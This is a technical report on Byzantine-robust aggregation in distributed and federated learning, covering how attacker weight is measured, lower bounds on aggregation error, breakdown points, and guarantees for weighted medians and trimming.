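# Attacker weight and the failure of robust aggregation in distributed learning

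## How nodes' updates are combined, and how attacker weight is measured

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A company may split the work among the servers in its data centre. A group of hospitals may train a model together without sharing patient records, and a phone maker may use millions of handsets to improve its keyboard's word prediction. Each participating machine or organisation is a node, also called a worker, client, device or agent. When the data stay on the nodes, the method is usually called federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for phones, whose data are private and often too bulky to upload. In federated learning, a node sends only an update, a list of numbers that describes how it would change the model based on its own data.

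Nodes can crash, malfunction or be taken over by an adversary. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a primer on the field, uses "Byzantine" for nodes with corrupt data and for machines that misbehave in any way. The term comes from a 1982 thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. This report calls any Byzantine node an attacker, whatever the cause of its behaviour. In the model used in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an attacker may send anything, knows the whole system, including the updates of all other nodes, and can collude with other attackers. Few real attackers have all these abilities, but a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also covers every weaker fault, including a broken memory chip.

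### One round of training

A model is a long vector of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to lower a loss function, which measures the model's errors. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes steps the opposite way. With a server in the middle, a round in the model of Blanchard and colleagues goes as follows. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n nodes. Each honest node draws a random sample of training examples, computes the gradient on that sample and returns it. An attacker returns whatever vector it likes. The server then feeds all the vectors into an aggregation rule F, the function that turns many updates into one, and takes a step of size γₜ:

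xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The server itself counts as reliable.

F is usually an average, sometimes a weighted one. In McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging, the server picks a random fraction of the nodes each round. Each of these runs several training steps on its own data and returns the resulting parameters, which the server averages, weighting each node by its number of examples. A phone with 2,000 examples therefore has twenty times the weight of a phone with 100. The attacker weight, α, is the attackers' share of the total weight. A server can also adjust the weights during training. In a simulation in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), four of the ten nodes were malicious, and a rule that learns and caps the weights drove the attackers' weights close to zero.

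Some systems have no server. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, describe a round in which each node takes a training step on its own data, exchanges the result with its neighbours in the network, and replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The weights Wᵢⱼ around an honest node add up to one. A node at 1.0 that gives itself weight 0.5 and gives 0.25 each to neighbours at 0.8 and 1.6 moves to 1.1. This averaging is called gossip. Without attackers, repeating it on a connected network brings all nodes to the average of their starting values. In gossip, an attacker can also send a different vector along each of its connections.

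### Why the plain mean fails

One attacker can completely control an average. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for any fixed linear combination that gives the attacker a nonzero weight. In their proof, the attacker cancels what the others contribute and adds what it wants. Suppose five nodes have equal weights and the four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. To make the mean −5, the attacker sends −29, because (4.0 − 29)/5 = −5. If it sends an arbitrary value such as 100, the mean is 20.8. The median of the five values is 1.0 whatever the attacker sends.

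With unequal weights the median needs a small change. Sort the values, add up their weights from the smallest value upward, and stop at the first value where the running total passes one half. When the total lands on exactly one half, the convention of Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, is to take the midpoint between that value and the next. Now let the attacker's weight grow while the four honest nodes share the rest equally:

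| Attacker weight α | Weight of each honest node | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 40.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 50.5 | 50.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 100 |

When the attacker holds 0.4 of the weight, the running total of weights goes 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60. It passes one half at 1.1, so the median is 1.1, which is at the edge of the honest values. The attacker cannot push the median any further, whatever number it sends. When the attacker holds 0.6, the honest nodes hold only 0.4, and the median is the attacker's value.

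The breakdown point is the smallest attacker weight at which the error has no guaranteed bound. For the weighted median in this example, it is one half. No rule that uses only the updates can have a higher breakdown point. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) states that the error can be infinite once attackers outnumber honest nodes. For training as a whole, the breakdown point can be below one half if honest nodes differ enough.

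A bounded error can still be large. Suppose the honest nodes had sent 0.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.8. Their mean is 1.0, as before, but at attacker weight 0.4 the weighted median is now 1.8. The error has grown from 0.1 to 0.8 at the same attacker weight, only because the honest nodes' values are further apart.

### Two reasons why honest nodes differ

The honest spread is the distance of honest updates from their own average. It has two sources, gradient noise (σ) and heterogeneity. Both occur in word prediction on a phone keyboard, one of the uses McMahan and colleagues had in mind. A cook's phone might train each night on a handful of her messages. If Monday's messages are about a birthday and Tuesday's are about a late bus, the two updates differ even though her writing habits haven't changed. This difference is gradient noise. Its standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root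 of the sample size, so using sixteen times as many messages cuts the noise to a quarter. If a solicitor's phone trains the same way on his messages, her updates will keep pulling the model towards "simmer" and his towards "hereby". This lasting difference is heterogeneity, and larger samples don't reduce it.

He and colleagues bound the two sources of variation separately. Let fᵢ be the loss on all of node i's data and f the average of these losses over the honest nodes. The squared distance between a sampled gradient and the node's full gradient ∇fᵢ is on average at most σ². The squared distance between ∇fᵢ and ∇f, averaged over the honest nodes, is at most ζ². A looser form of the second bound, G² + B²‖∇f‖², lets nodes disagree more where the average gradient is large; when B is zero, G equals ζ. Nobody can tell from one odd update alone whether it comes from a small sample, an unusual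 user or an attacker.

### Five aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule should stay close to the average of the honest nodes' updates even when some of its inputs are arbitrary. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules taken from statistics. One of them, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each parameter separately, so it can return a vector that no node sent.

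The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops a fraction β at the top and the same at the bottom, and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, it drops 0.9 and 100 from the five values above and returns 1.03. β must be at least the attackers' share of the nodes, and because the rule trims both ends, nothing remains to average once that share reaches half. *FLTrust* (2020) therefore reports experimental results for the trimmed mean only below that share.

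The geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the updates. It treats each update as a whole vector, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) compute it approximately through repeated weighted averages, which works even when encryption hides the individual updates from the server. This takes about three times as much communication as a plain mean.

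Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the received updates unchanged. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where f is the number of attackers it is meant to withstand, and it picks the update with the smallest sum. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n. The sum must include only near neighbours, because otherwise one attacker could send a huge vector that drags the average far away, and a second could send exactly that average and have it selected.

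Clipping keeps every update but limits how far each one can move the result. In the centered clipping of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server starts from a reference point, by default the result of the previous round. It shortens any deviation from that point longer than a radius τ to length τ, then moves by the average of the resulting deviations. With a reference point of 1.0 and τ = 0.1, the five values give 1.02, and the attacker's 100 moves the result no further than the honest 1.1 does.

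These methods can introduce error even when no attacker is present. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of honest nodes that each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum must return +1 or −1, however many nodes there are. Skewed updates cause a similar error. If they follow the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, their mean is 1.5 and their median is about 1.26, and adding nodes does not close the gap. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves that centered clipping is equivalent to aggregation with the Huber loss, which penalises small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their length. Both can give biased results when outliers are present, and they fail when the honest data differ strongly and there are many outliers.

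Trimmed mean and Krum also need a number before training starts, β for trimmed mean and f for Krum. That number is the assumed bound, α_max, which is the largest attacker weight the rule is set up to handle. Most robust rules need one, according to *Federated Learning* (2021), a signal processing overview. The median is an exception, but it still fails when the attackers hold half of the weight.

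### Four ways to count attacker weight

A bound of 0.3 on attacker weight means little unless the reader knows what it is a fraction of. The simplest measure is the fraction of nodes that are attackers, f/n. Blanchard and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Karimireddy and colleagues all use this measure.

When the server weights nodes by how much data they have, the attackers' weight is their share of the declared data. For privacy reasons, the server cannot inspect the data to check these declarations. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes attackers with very little data claiming an ordinary amount, and attackers with an ordinary amount claiming far more. If ten nodes hold 100 examples each and the one attacker among them declares 900, it gets half of the weight despite being a tenth of the nodes. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach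 to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) defines the attackers' share, ε, as the larger of their share of nodes and their share of samples.

Pillutla and colleagues use ρ for the corrupted devices' share of weight in the whole population, and θ for their share among the devices picked in a single round. The two can differ considerably. For example, if all devices have equal weight and 30% of a very large population are attackers, a random draw of ten devices contains five or more attackers about 15% of the time.

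Some servers change the model whenever any node reports, without waiting for the others. Faster nodes report more often and so have more influence. Dahan and Levy therefore measure the attackers' share of the updates received. They require that, at every moment of training, attackers have sent at most a fraction λ of all updates so far, with λ below one half. Two attackers among ten nodes send exactly half of the updates if each reports four times as often as each of the other eight.

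In a peer-to-peer network, as He and colleagues explain, the weight of the attackers' connections around each honest node matters, rather than the attackers' total share of the network. They write δᵢ for that weight at node i and δ_max for the largest such value, which is the neighbour attacker weight, b. With one attacker among a hundred nodes, δ_max is 0.3 if a single honest neighbour gives its connection to the attacker that much weight.

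The four counts agree when every node has the same weight, declares the same amount of data, reports once per round and, if there is no server, listens to all nodes equally. If any of these conditions fails, a bound on one count no longer bounds the others.

| Letter | Source | What it counts | Relation to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| f/n | Blanchard and colleagues | share of nodes | α if weights are equal |
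| δ | Karimireddy and colleagues | share of nodes | α if weights are equal |
| ρ | Pillutla and colleagues | share of weight, all devices | α over the whole population |
| θ | Pillutla and colleagues | share of weight, devices in one round | α in that round |
| λ | Dahan and Levy | share of updates received | α if weights are update counts |
| δ_max | He and colleagues | largest share of connection weight around an honest node | b; equals α if all nodes connect equally |

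The same letters also have other meanings. Karimireddy and colleagues, and Dahan and Levy, use ρ for the honest spread. Blanchard and colleagues use α for an angle, Pillutla and colleagues use it for the weight of a single device, and He and colleagues use b for the number of attackers.

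## Impossibility proofs: attackers that look like unusual honest nodes

A better aggregation rule can fix errors caused by poor design, but no rule can prevent all errors. The proofs use the fact that the same updates can come from two different sets of honest nodes with different averages. The server receives identical input in both cases and returns the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one.

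### One set of updates, two explanations

Suppose ten phones with equal weights take part in a round. For one parameter, three report 1 and seven report 0. Attackers may control the three phones reporting 1, in which case the honest average is 0. Or those three may be honest phones that belong to solicitors, while three of the phones reporting 0 are controlled by attackers who want to keep legal vocabulary out of the model. In that case, three honest phones report 1 and four report 0, so the honest average is 3/7, or about 0.43.

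If the server returns 0, as the median does, it is exactly right when the solicitors are fake and off by 0.43 when they are real. The safest answer is 0.21, halfway between the two averages, because it is off by about 0.21 either way.

The argument works for any weights. Let a group of total weight α report z, and let all other nodes report 0. If the group is attacking, the honest average is 0. If the group is honest and an equal weight of the zeros is attacking, the honest nodes hold 1 − α of the weight and their average is αz/(1 − α). Whatever the rule returns, its distances to these two averages add up to at least αz/(1 − α). One of them is therefore at least

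αz / (2(1 − α))

A rule that makes random choices does no better, because its expected distances obey the same inequality.

A larger z means a larger error, so the result depends on how far apart honest nodes can be. Suppose their variance is at most G². If the group at z is honest, it holds a share p = α/(1 − α) of the honest weight, and the honest variance is

p(1 − p)z² = α(1 − 2α)z² / (1 − α)²

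The largest z that respects the limit is G(1 − α)/√(α(1 − 2α)). Putting this value into the error gives a floor for every rule:

error ≥ (G/2) · √(α / (1 − 2α))

This derivation is the report's own. Published proofs reach the same formula or a stronger one.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound twice as high. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average never exceeds κ times the honest variance. With f attackers among n nodes, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which equals α/(1 − 2α) when weights are equal. Taking the square root gives a worst-case error of at least G√(α/(1 − 2α)).

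The factor of two comes from a symmetric arrangement in which f nodes report −1, f nodes report +1 and the rest report 0. Either end group could be the attackers, so the honest average is either +f/(n − f) or −f/(n − f). These averages are twice as far apart as in the two-group version, and the honest variance is no larger. With ten nodes and three at each end, even the natural answer of 0 is off by 0.43 in both cases. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues use a very similar arrangement in a 2026 paper on MultiKrum, a rule that averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best. When MultiKrum averages n − f updates and attackers make up less than a third of the nodes, a slight asymmetry makes it discard one end group and keep the other, so its error can be twice that of answering 0.

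| Attacker weight α | Distance z of the odd group | Floor with two groups | Floor with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.18G | 0.18G | 0.35G |
| 0.2 | 2.31G | 0.29G | 0.58G |
| 0.3 | 2.02G | 0.43G | 0.87G |
| 0.4 | 2.12G | 0.71G | 1.41G |
| 0.45 | 2.59G | 1.06G | 2.12G |

At an attacker weight of 0.1, the odd group sits more than 3G away from everyone else. It looks suspicious, but the server would be wrong to discard it if it is honest. Above one third, the group is no longer odd, because it would make up most of the honest weight if it were honest. The floor grows without limit as α approaches one half. At one half, the honest nodes can all agree on one value while the attackers all agree on another, so even identical honest data offers no protection.

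Small attacker weights do disproportionate harm because the floor falls only with the square root of α. With two groups, one attacker in a hundred nodes leaves a floor of 0.05G, which is more than a quarter of the floor with ten attackers.

The argument also works with unequal weights. It requires two separate groups that contradict each other, each with a total weight within the assumed bound. Suppose a server weights hospitals by the amount of data they declare. Two large hospitals have a weight of 0.3 each, and dozens of small ones share the remaining 0.4. If the server wants to tolerate an attacker weight of 0.3, either large hospital could be the attacker, and the floor is 0.87G even though only one node among dozens is malicious. Without a server, the same reasoning applies to the weights of the connections around each node.

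### More rounds remove noise but not heterogeneity

Observing the same nodes over many rounds gives a server some help in identifying attackers that hide behind gradient noise, because the noise averages out. Heterogeneity in the honest nodes' data does not average out, so additional rounds do not help the server distinguish an attacker from an honest node with unusual data.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) separate the two effects in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. When nodes send raw gradients, both σ² and G² contribute to a permanent error, and the paper's lower bounds show that neither contribution is an artefact of the analysis. When each honest node instead sends a running average of its past gradients (momentum), the permanent error in the upper bound no longer depends on σ but still depends on G.

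The floor for a full training run applies to the squared length of the gradient of the honest nodes' average loss at the final model, which would be zero after perfect training. *Fixing by Mixing* credits a 2022 paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi with proving that this squared length cannot be guaranteed to fall below the order of (f/n)G². For small α, this floor matches the formula above apart from a constant. Near α = 1/2 it is much weaker, because α/(1 − 2α) grows without limit while α stays below one half.

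In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the final error into an optimisation error, which shrinks as nodes compute more gradients, and a Byzantine error, which remains however many they compute. They prove that the Byzantine error, measured as the length of the gradient, is at least of the order ζ√(ρδ), where ζ is the same as G, ρ measures how imprecise the aggregation rule is, and δ is the server's estimate of the attackers' share, which must be no smaller than the true share.

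### When disagreement grows with the gradient

All these floors assume that one number, G, limits the disagreement between honest nodes for every setting of the model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks.

Their counterexample has two honest nodes, one parameter x and one data point per node. The first node's loss is x²/2, so its gradient is x. The second node's data point carries no information about x, so its loss is constant and its gradient is 0. The average gradient is x/2, and each node's gradient lies x/2 away from it. The variance is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough.

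The looser, two-part bound from the previous section solves the problem. It goes by the name of (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity and requires, for every x,

average over honest nodes of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖²

where fᵢ is the loss of node i and f the average loss of the honest nodes. In the example, the squared average gradient is also x²/4, so the bound holds with G = 0 and B = 1. B has no unit. It describes how strongly honest nodes disagree relative to the direction in which they move the model together.

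The wider definition covers more learning problems and also gives attackers more room. The theorem of Allouah and colleagues concerns algorithms that promise a final model whose loss is within ε of the honest minimum. The honest average loss has a curvature between μ and L, with 0 < μ < L, and G is positive. An algorithm can keep such a promise for all problems of this kind only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)  and  ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

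The breakdown point is thus at most 1/(2 + B²): one half when B is zero, one third when B² is 1, and one quarter when B² is 2. Below it, the error still has a floor. Expressed as the length of the gradient at the final model and in terms of α, the floor is

(G/2) · √(α / (1 − (2 + B²)α))

With B = 0, this is exactly the two-group formula derived earlier. For twenty nodes with equal weights it gives the following values:

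| Attackers among 20 nodes | α | Floor if B² = 0 | Floor if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.29G | 0.50G |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.35G | the error has no limit |

Adding a fifth attacker raises the floor by about 20% if B² is 0, but removes the guarantee if B² is 2, even though fifteen of the twenty nodes are honest. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates the condition with "at most" in place of "less than", which would leave the case of five attackers open. The original proof covers a share of exactly 1/(2 + B²), so it rules out a guarantee in that case.

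B is harder to establish for a real system. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L_max is the steepest curvature of any honest node's loss. If L_max is five times μ, this gives B² = 9 and a threshold of one eleventh. The formula gives only an upper bound, so the true B may be much smaller. The theorem also describes the worst problem with a given G and B. A particular system with B² = 9 may survive more than one attacker in eleven, but no proof that uses only G and B can guarantee this. In the paper's experiments, which a later section describes, training failed well before attackers made up half of the nodes.

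### How the proof works

The proof extends the two explanations from single updates to whole loss functions. It divides the nodes into three groups, each with a bowl-shaped loss:

- The z group has f nodes with loss (a/2)‖x − z‖². Their minimum is at z.
- The flat group has n − 2f nodes with loss ‖x‖²/(2K). Their minimum is at 0, but for large K the bowl is so shallow that they hardly care where x is.
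- The zero group has f nodes with loss (a/2)‖x‖². Their minimum is at 0, and their bowl is as steep as that of the z group.

If the zero group is attacking, the honest nodes are the z group and the flat group, and the honest minimum lies between 0 and z. If the z group is attacking, the honest minimum is 0. The n loss functions are the same in both cases. Any model the server picks is off from one of the two minima by at least half the distance between them. This holds however the server chooses, even if it knows every node's complete loss function.

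The last step is to place the two minima as far apart as G and B permit. With B² = 2, four attackers among twenty nodes, and units in which μ = 1 and G = 1, the proof sets a = 3, K = 3 and z = 4/3. The honest minimum is then at 1 if the z group is honest and at 0 otherwise. Whatever point the server picks, it is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, which is the 0.50G in the table.

With five attackers, a is again 3, but the attackers can make K as large as they like. In the proof, z² grows in proportion to K. Here z² = K/12, so z is 10 when K = 1,200 and 100 when K = 120,000. When the z group is honest, the honest minimum is almost exactly at z, so the server must choose between 0 and z, however large the attackers make z.

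Honest nodes can have minima 100 apart even when G is only 1, because G limits their disagreement at the honest minimum, where it is tiny. There, the flat nodes pull back towards 0 with a force of only z/K, or 100/120,000, and a slight pull from the z group balances it. Far from that minimum, the z group sends large gradients while the flat group sends almost none. The disagreement is then large, but so is the average gradient, and the B² term has to cover the disagreement that G does not.

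Whether it can do so depends on the sizes of the groups. As K grows, the flat nodes' gradients shrink to nothing. A share p = α/(1 − α) of the honest nodes then sends some gradient g and the rest send about 0. The average is pg and the variance is p(1 − p)g², so the ratio of the variance to the squared average is

(1 − p)/p = (1 − 2α)/α

With four attackers among twenty nodes, the ratio is 3, which exceeds B² = 2, so the attackers must keep K small. With five attackers, the ratio is exactly 2, and K is no longer limited. Setting the ratio equal to B² and solving for α gives α = 1/(2 + B²).

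This is why the breakdown point can be so far below one half. The flat nodes are honest but have no data relevant to the question, and the attackers hold half of the weight among the remaining nodes. A large B means that on some questions only a small minority of honest nodes has relevant data, and attackers need only match that minority's weight.

Rules that are less precise than the theoretical optimum face a higher floor. Ruan and colleagues construct, for any robustness coefficient κ with κB² < 1, a learning problem and a rule with that coefficient for which the squared gradient ends up at least of the order

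κG² / (1 − κB²)

With the best possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), this expression has the same form as the floor of Allouah and colleagues. With four attackers among twenty nodes and B² = 2, that coefficient is 1/3 and the expression equals G². It rises to 4.5G² for a rule with κ = 0.45, and at κ = 0.5 there is no guarantee. But the result concerns only what κ alone can guarantee. Ruan and colleagues choose the rule in their proof to be as harmful as its κ allows, and another rule with the same κ may do better.

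### When exact recovery is possible

Every floor so far contains G as a factor, so it is zero when G is zero. In that case, all honest gradients are zero wherever their average is zero. If the losses are also convex, the honest nodes share a minimum. But a shared minimum is not quite enough to prevent attackers from doing harm.

Suppose five nodes fit a model with two parameters whose correct values are 1 and 2. Three honest nodes have data only on the first parameter, and their losses are lowest whenever it equals 1. A fourth honest node has data only on the second parameter and reports that it is 2. The fifth node, an attacker, also claims to have data on the second parameter and reports 7. The solution (1, 2) minimizes every honest node's loss, but the server can't tell whether the second parameter is 2 or 7, and the attacker could equally have reported 7,000.

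This group lacks redundancy, which requires that any n − 2f honest nodes determine the same minimum as all the honest nodes together. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) studied this condition for exact recovery, and Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) relaxed it to allow minima that lie a small distance apart. In the example, n − 2f is 3, and the three nodes with data on the first parameter have none on the second. If one of them had data on the second parameter instead, any three honest nodes would cover both parameters, and two reports of 2 would outnumber the attacker's 7.

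To see why redundancy is sufficient, assume that each relevant set of nodes has a single minimum. The server looks for n − f nodes among which every subset of n − 2f has the same minimum. The honest nodes form such a set, so the search succeeds. The set the server finds may include up to f attackers, so at least n − 2f of its members are honest. By redundancy, these honest members have their minimum at the correct solution, and so does every other subset of n − 2f nodes in the set.

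Without redundancy, there are again two possible explanations. Some group of n − 2f honest nodes has a combined loss whose minimum differs from that of all the honest nodes. The f attackers can report losses with the same minimum as this group. The group and the attackers together number n − f, as many as the honest nodes, so without outside information the server has no reason to prefer either set.

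The search proves that recovery is possible, but it is a poor way to train a model. With twenty nodes and five attackers, it has to check 15,504 sets of fifteen nodes, each with 3,003 subsets of ten.

Redundancy and the 1/(2 + B²) threshold describe the same weakness. In the example with five nodes, one honest node in four has data on the second parameter, so the variance of the gradients in that direction is three times the squared average. That makes B² = 3 and the threshold one fifth, which is the attacker's share. The theorem requires a positive G, but the example fails at the same threshold with G = 0.

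Exact redundancy is plausible when the nodes are servers in a data centre that hold overlapping copies of one dataset. It is implausible for phones, because users such as a cook and a solicitor want different models. Ruan and colleagues mention an intermediate case, over-parameterised models, in which honest nodes' losses can differ and still share a minimum. But any one group of nodes can also have many other minima, so a shared minimum does not guarantee that n − 2f nodes are enough to identify it.

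### A claimed detection threshold

*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) proposes a different kind of limit. Its method looks for attackers in the eigenvalues of the updates' covariance matrix. The paper claims that attackers can be detected from gradients alone when σ²f² is below 0.25, where σ² bounds the variance of each coordinate of the honest gradients. It also claims that at or above 0.25, no algorithm using only gradients can reliably tell attacks from honest heterogeneity. If this were true, a server could calculate in advance whether it was safe.

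According to the three-sentence proof, attackers at or above the threshold can exactly match the mean and variance of honest gradients, while those below it must violate the variance bound to escape detection. The proof contains no calculation that leads to 0.25.

It is also unclear whether f is a share or a number of nodes. The abstract uses it as a share below one half, but the description of the attackers uses it as a number. If f is a number, four attackers and σ = 0.2 give 0.64, well above the threshold, whether the system has ten nodes or ten thousand. If f is a share, it gives the familiar breakdown point of one half when σ happens to be 1.

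Even when stated as a share, the threshold depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient ten times as large and σ² a hundred times as large. With f = 0.2 and an initial σ of 1, f²σ² rises from 0.04 to 4 and crosses the threshold. The attackers are no harder to find, because all updates have grown by the same factor.

The two-explanations argument also gives a counterexample to the claim that detection is possible below 0.25. Let one node in ten report 3.18 and the other nine report 0. If the odd node is honest and one of the zeros is an attacker, the honest standard deviation is 1. With σ = 1 and f = 0.1, σ²f² is 0.01, far below the threshold. No algorithm can tell from these updates which node is the attacker, and every rule risks an error of at least 0.18. Elsewhere in the same paper, Mishra uses a similar construction to prove a lower bound on the aggregation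 error. The attackers in that proof are indistinguishable from honest nodes by mean and variance, and the proof places no condition on σ²f².

Mishra also reports a detection rate of 97.7% when σ²f² is below 0.20. That rate applies only to the attacks tested and cannot rule out an attack designed to look like an unusual honest node. A general threshold must at least stay the same when the units change. The bound of 1/(2 + B²) meets this requirement, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies G by ten and leaves B unchanged.

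## Guarantee proofs: what weighted rules achieve under a bound on attacker weight

No rule can get below the error floors of the previous section. A guarantee sets an upper bound on the error of one particular rule. It states that the squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, whatever the attackers send, as long as their weight is at most α_max. The robustness coefficient κ usually grows with α. Its square root is easier to interpret because it gives the largest allowed error in honest standard deviations. For comparison, if a server knew that one randomly chosen node was honest, copying that node's update would give a root-mean-square error of one standard deviation. A guarantee with κ = 9 allows an error of up to three standard deviations, so it is weaker than what a single trusted node would provide.

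### Where the weight bound enters the proof

The weighted geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues is the point that minimises the total weighted distance to all updates. A proof by Dahan and Levy shows why the attackers' weight matters for this rule but their positions don't. Let z be the median, e its distance from the honest average, and r the weighted average distance of the honest updates from that average.

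1. The honest average is the mean of the honest updates, so e is at most the average distance from z to those updates.
2. The total weighted distance to all updates is no larger from z than from the honest average. Moving from the honest average to z brings the point at most e closer to each attacker, which saves at most αe. The total distance to the honest updates can therefore grow by at most αe.
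3. Dividing by the honest weight, 1 − α, gives e ≤ r + (α/(1 − α)) · e.

Solving for e gives

e ≤ (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) · r

The last step works only if α/(1 − α) is below one, which means α must be below one half. At α = 0.4 the ratio is 2/3, so e ≤ r + 2e/3, which gives e ≤ 3r. At α = 0.49 the bound on e rises to 25.5r.

No proof can lower this factor, because attackers can come arbitrarily close to it. In an example with one parameter and α = 0.4, honest nodes with a total weight just under 0.5 report 0, the other honest nodes, with a total weight just over 0.1, report 1, and the attackers report 100. The weighted median is 1, while the honest average is about 0.17. The error is 0.83, which is three times the average honest distance of 0.28.

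Pillutla and colleagues use an older bound with a factor twice as large. If attackers hold a share α of the weight in a round, the distance from z to any chosen reference point is at most

2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)

times the largest distance from an honest update to that point. The factor is 2.25 at α = 0.1, 3.5 at 0.3 and 11 at 0.45. The extra 2 is the price of allowing any reference point. Dahan and Levy's first step works only for the honest average, whereas Pillutla and colleagues want the distance to the best possible model. They then convert it into a bound on the loss, which squares the distance. Near one half, a small increase in attacker weight therefore costs even more in loss than in distance.

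A single unusual phone can also make the largest honest distance much larger than the average. If 999 honest phones are at distance 1 and one is at distance 10, the largest distance is 10 and the average is 1.009. For nodes with equal weights, *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves the bound with the same factor but with the average distance in place of the largest, so a single unusual phone has less effect on it.

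The guarantee of Pillutla and colleagues holds only if the nodes take part faithfully in the repeated encrypted averages from which the server computes the median. An attacker may send any update, but it may not change its contribution from one pass to the next. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built only on such averages can withstand attackers that misbehave during the aggregation itself.

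The condition α < 1/2 concerns weight, so the number of attackers that a system tolerates depends on how evenly the weight is spread. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) notes that, for weighted medians in general, corrupting a single object can break the median if that object outweighs all the others together. In the previous section's example, the median's guarantee covers any one malicious hospital but not every pair, because the two large hospitals have a weight of 0.3 each and together hold 0.6.

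### Counting updates when nodes report at different speeds

In asynchronous training, the server doesn't wait for slow nodes. In Dahan and Levy's method, it keeps the latest update from every node and weights each one by the number of updates the node has sent so far. An honest node's update draws on all its past gradients through a form of momentum, so the noise in it falls as the node sends more updates.

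Suppose one honest node has reported 900 times and another 100 times, and their updates have variances of σ²/900 and σ²/100. Averaging the updates with equal weights wastes much of the faster node's work and gives a variance of 0.0028σ². Weighting them by the number of reports gives 0.0010σ², the same as one node would achieve with 1,000 samples.

Once the weights are update counts, the attackers' share of the nodes no longer appears in the proof. Dahan and Levy call a rule (c, λ)-weighted robust if, whenever honest nodes hold at least 1 − λ of the total weight, the expected squared distance from the output to the weighted honest average is at most cρ². Here ρ² is a weighted average of bounds on the honest nodes' individual squared deviations. (The definition as printed leaves out the square on the distance, but the proofs include it.) The constant c is the counterpart of κ for unequal weights.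 For the weighted geometric median and the weighted coordinate-wise median, squaring the factor derived above gives

c = (1 + α/(1 − 2α))² = ((1 − α)/(1 − 2α))²

Weighting nodes by their update counts can change α greatly. In one of Dahan and Levy's simulations, 8 of 17 nodes are attackers but send only 30% of the updates. With equal weights, α would be 0.47 and the factor on the average honest distance would be 9. Weighting by update count lowers α to 0.3 and the factor to 1.75. The weighted rules reached higher test accuracy than the unweighted ones in these comparisons, which used two image datasets and three random seeds.

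Those attackers were slow, though. If one fast attacker among nine nodes sends 40% of the updates, weighting by update count gives it 0.4 of the total weight and a factor of 3, whereas equal weights would give it a ninth of the weight and a factor of 1.14. Weighting by update count improves the guarantee only when the fast nodes are mostly honest, and the server can't check whether they are.

### Trimming around a median

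Both weighted medians have c = 1 even when α is zero, and they can discard most of the honest nodes' information when there is hardly any attack. *Fixing by Mixing* illustrates this with honest nodes split evenly between −1 and +1. Suppose there are 100 honest nodes and one attacker, who reports +1. The median is +1, because 51 nodes report it, while the honest average is 0. One attacker among 101 nodes has caused an error of one standard deviation, whereas the floor for that attacker weight is only 0.1 standard deviations.

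Dahan and Levy fix this with a trimming step. The server computes a weighted median as an anchor and sorts the updates by their distance from it. Starting with the nearest, it keeps updates until their total weight reaches 1 − λ, counting only part of the last update's weight if necessary. It then outputs the weighted average of the updates it kept.

In the example with 101 nodes and λ = 1/101, the anchor is +1. The server keeps all 51 updates at +1 and 49 of the 50 at −1, which gives an average of 0.02. The error falls from 1 to 0.02.

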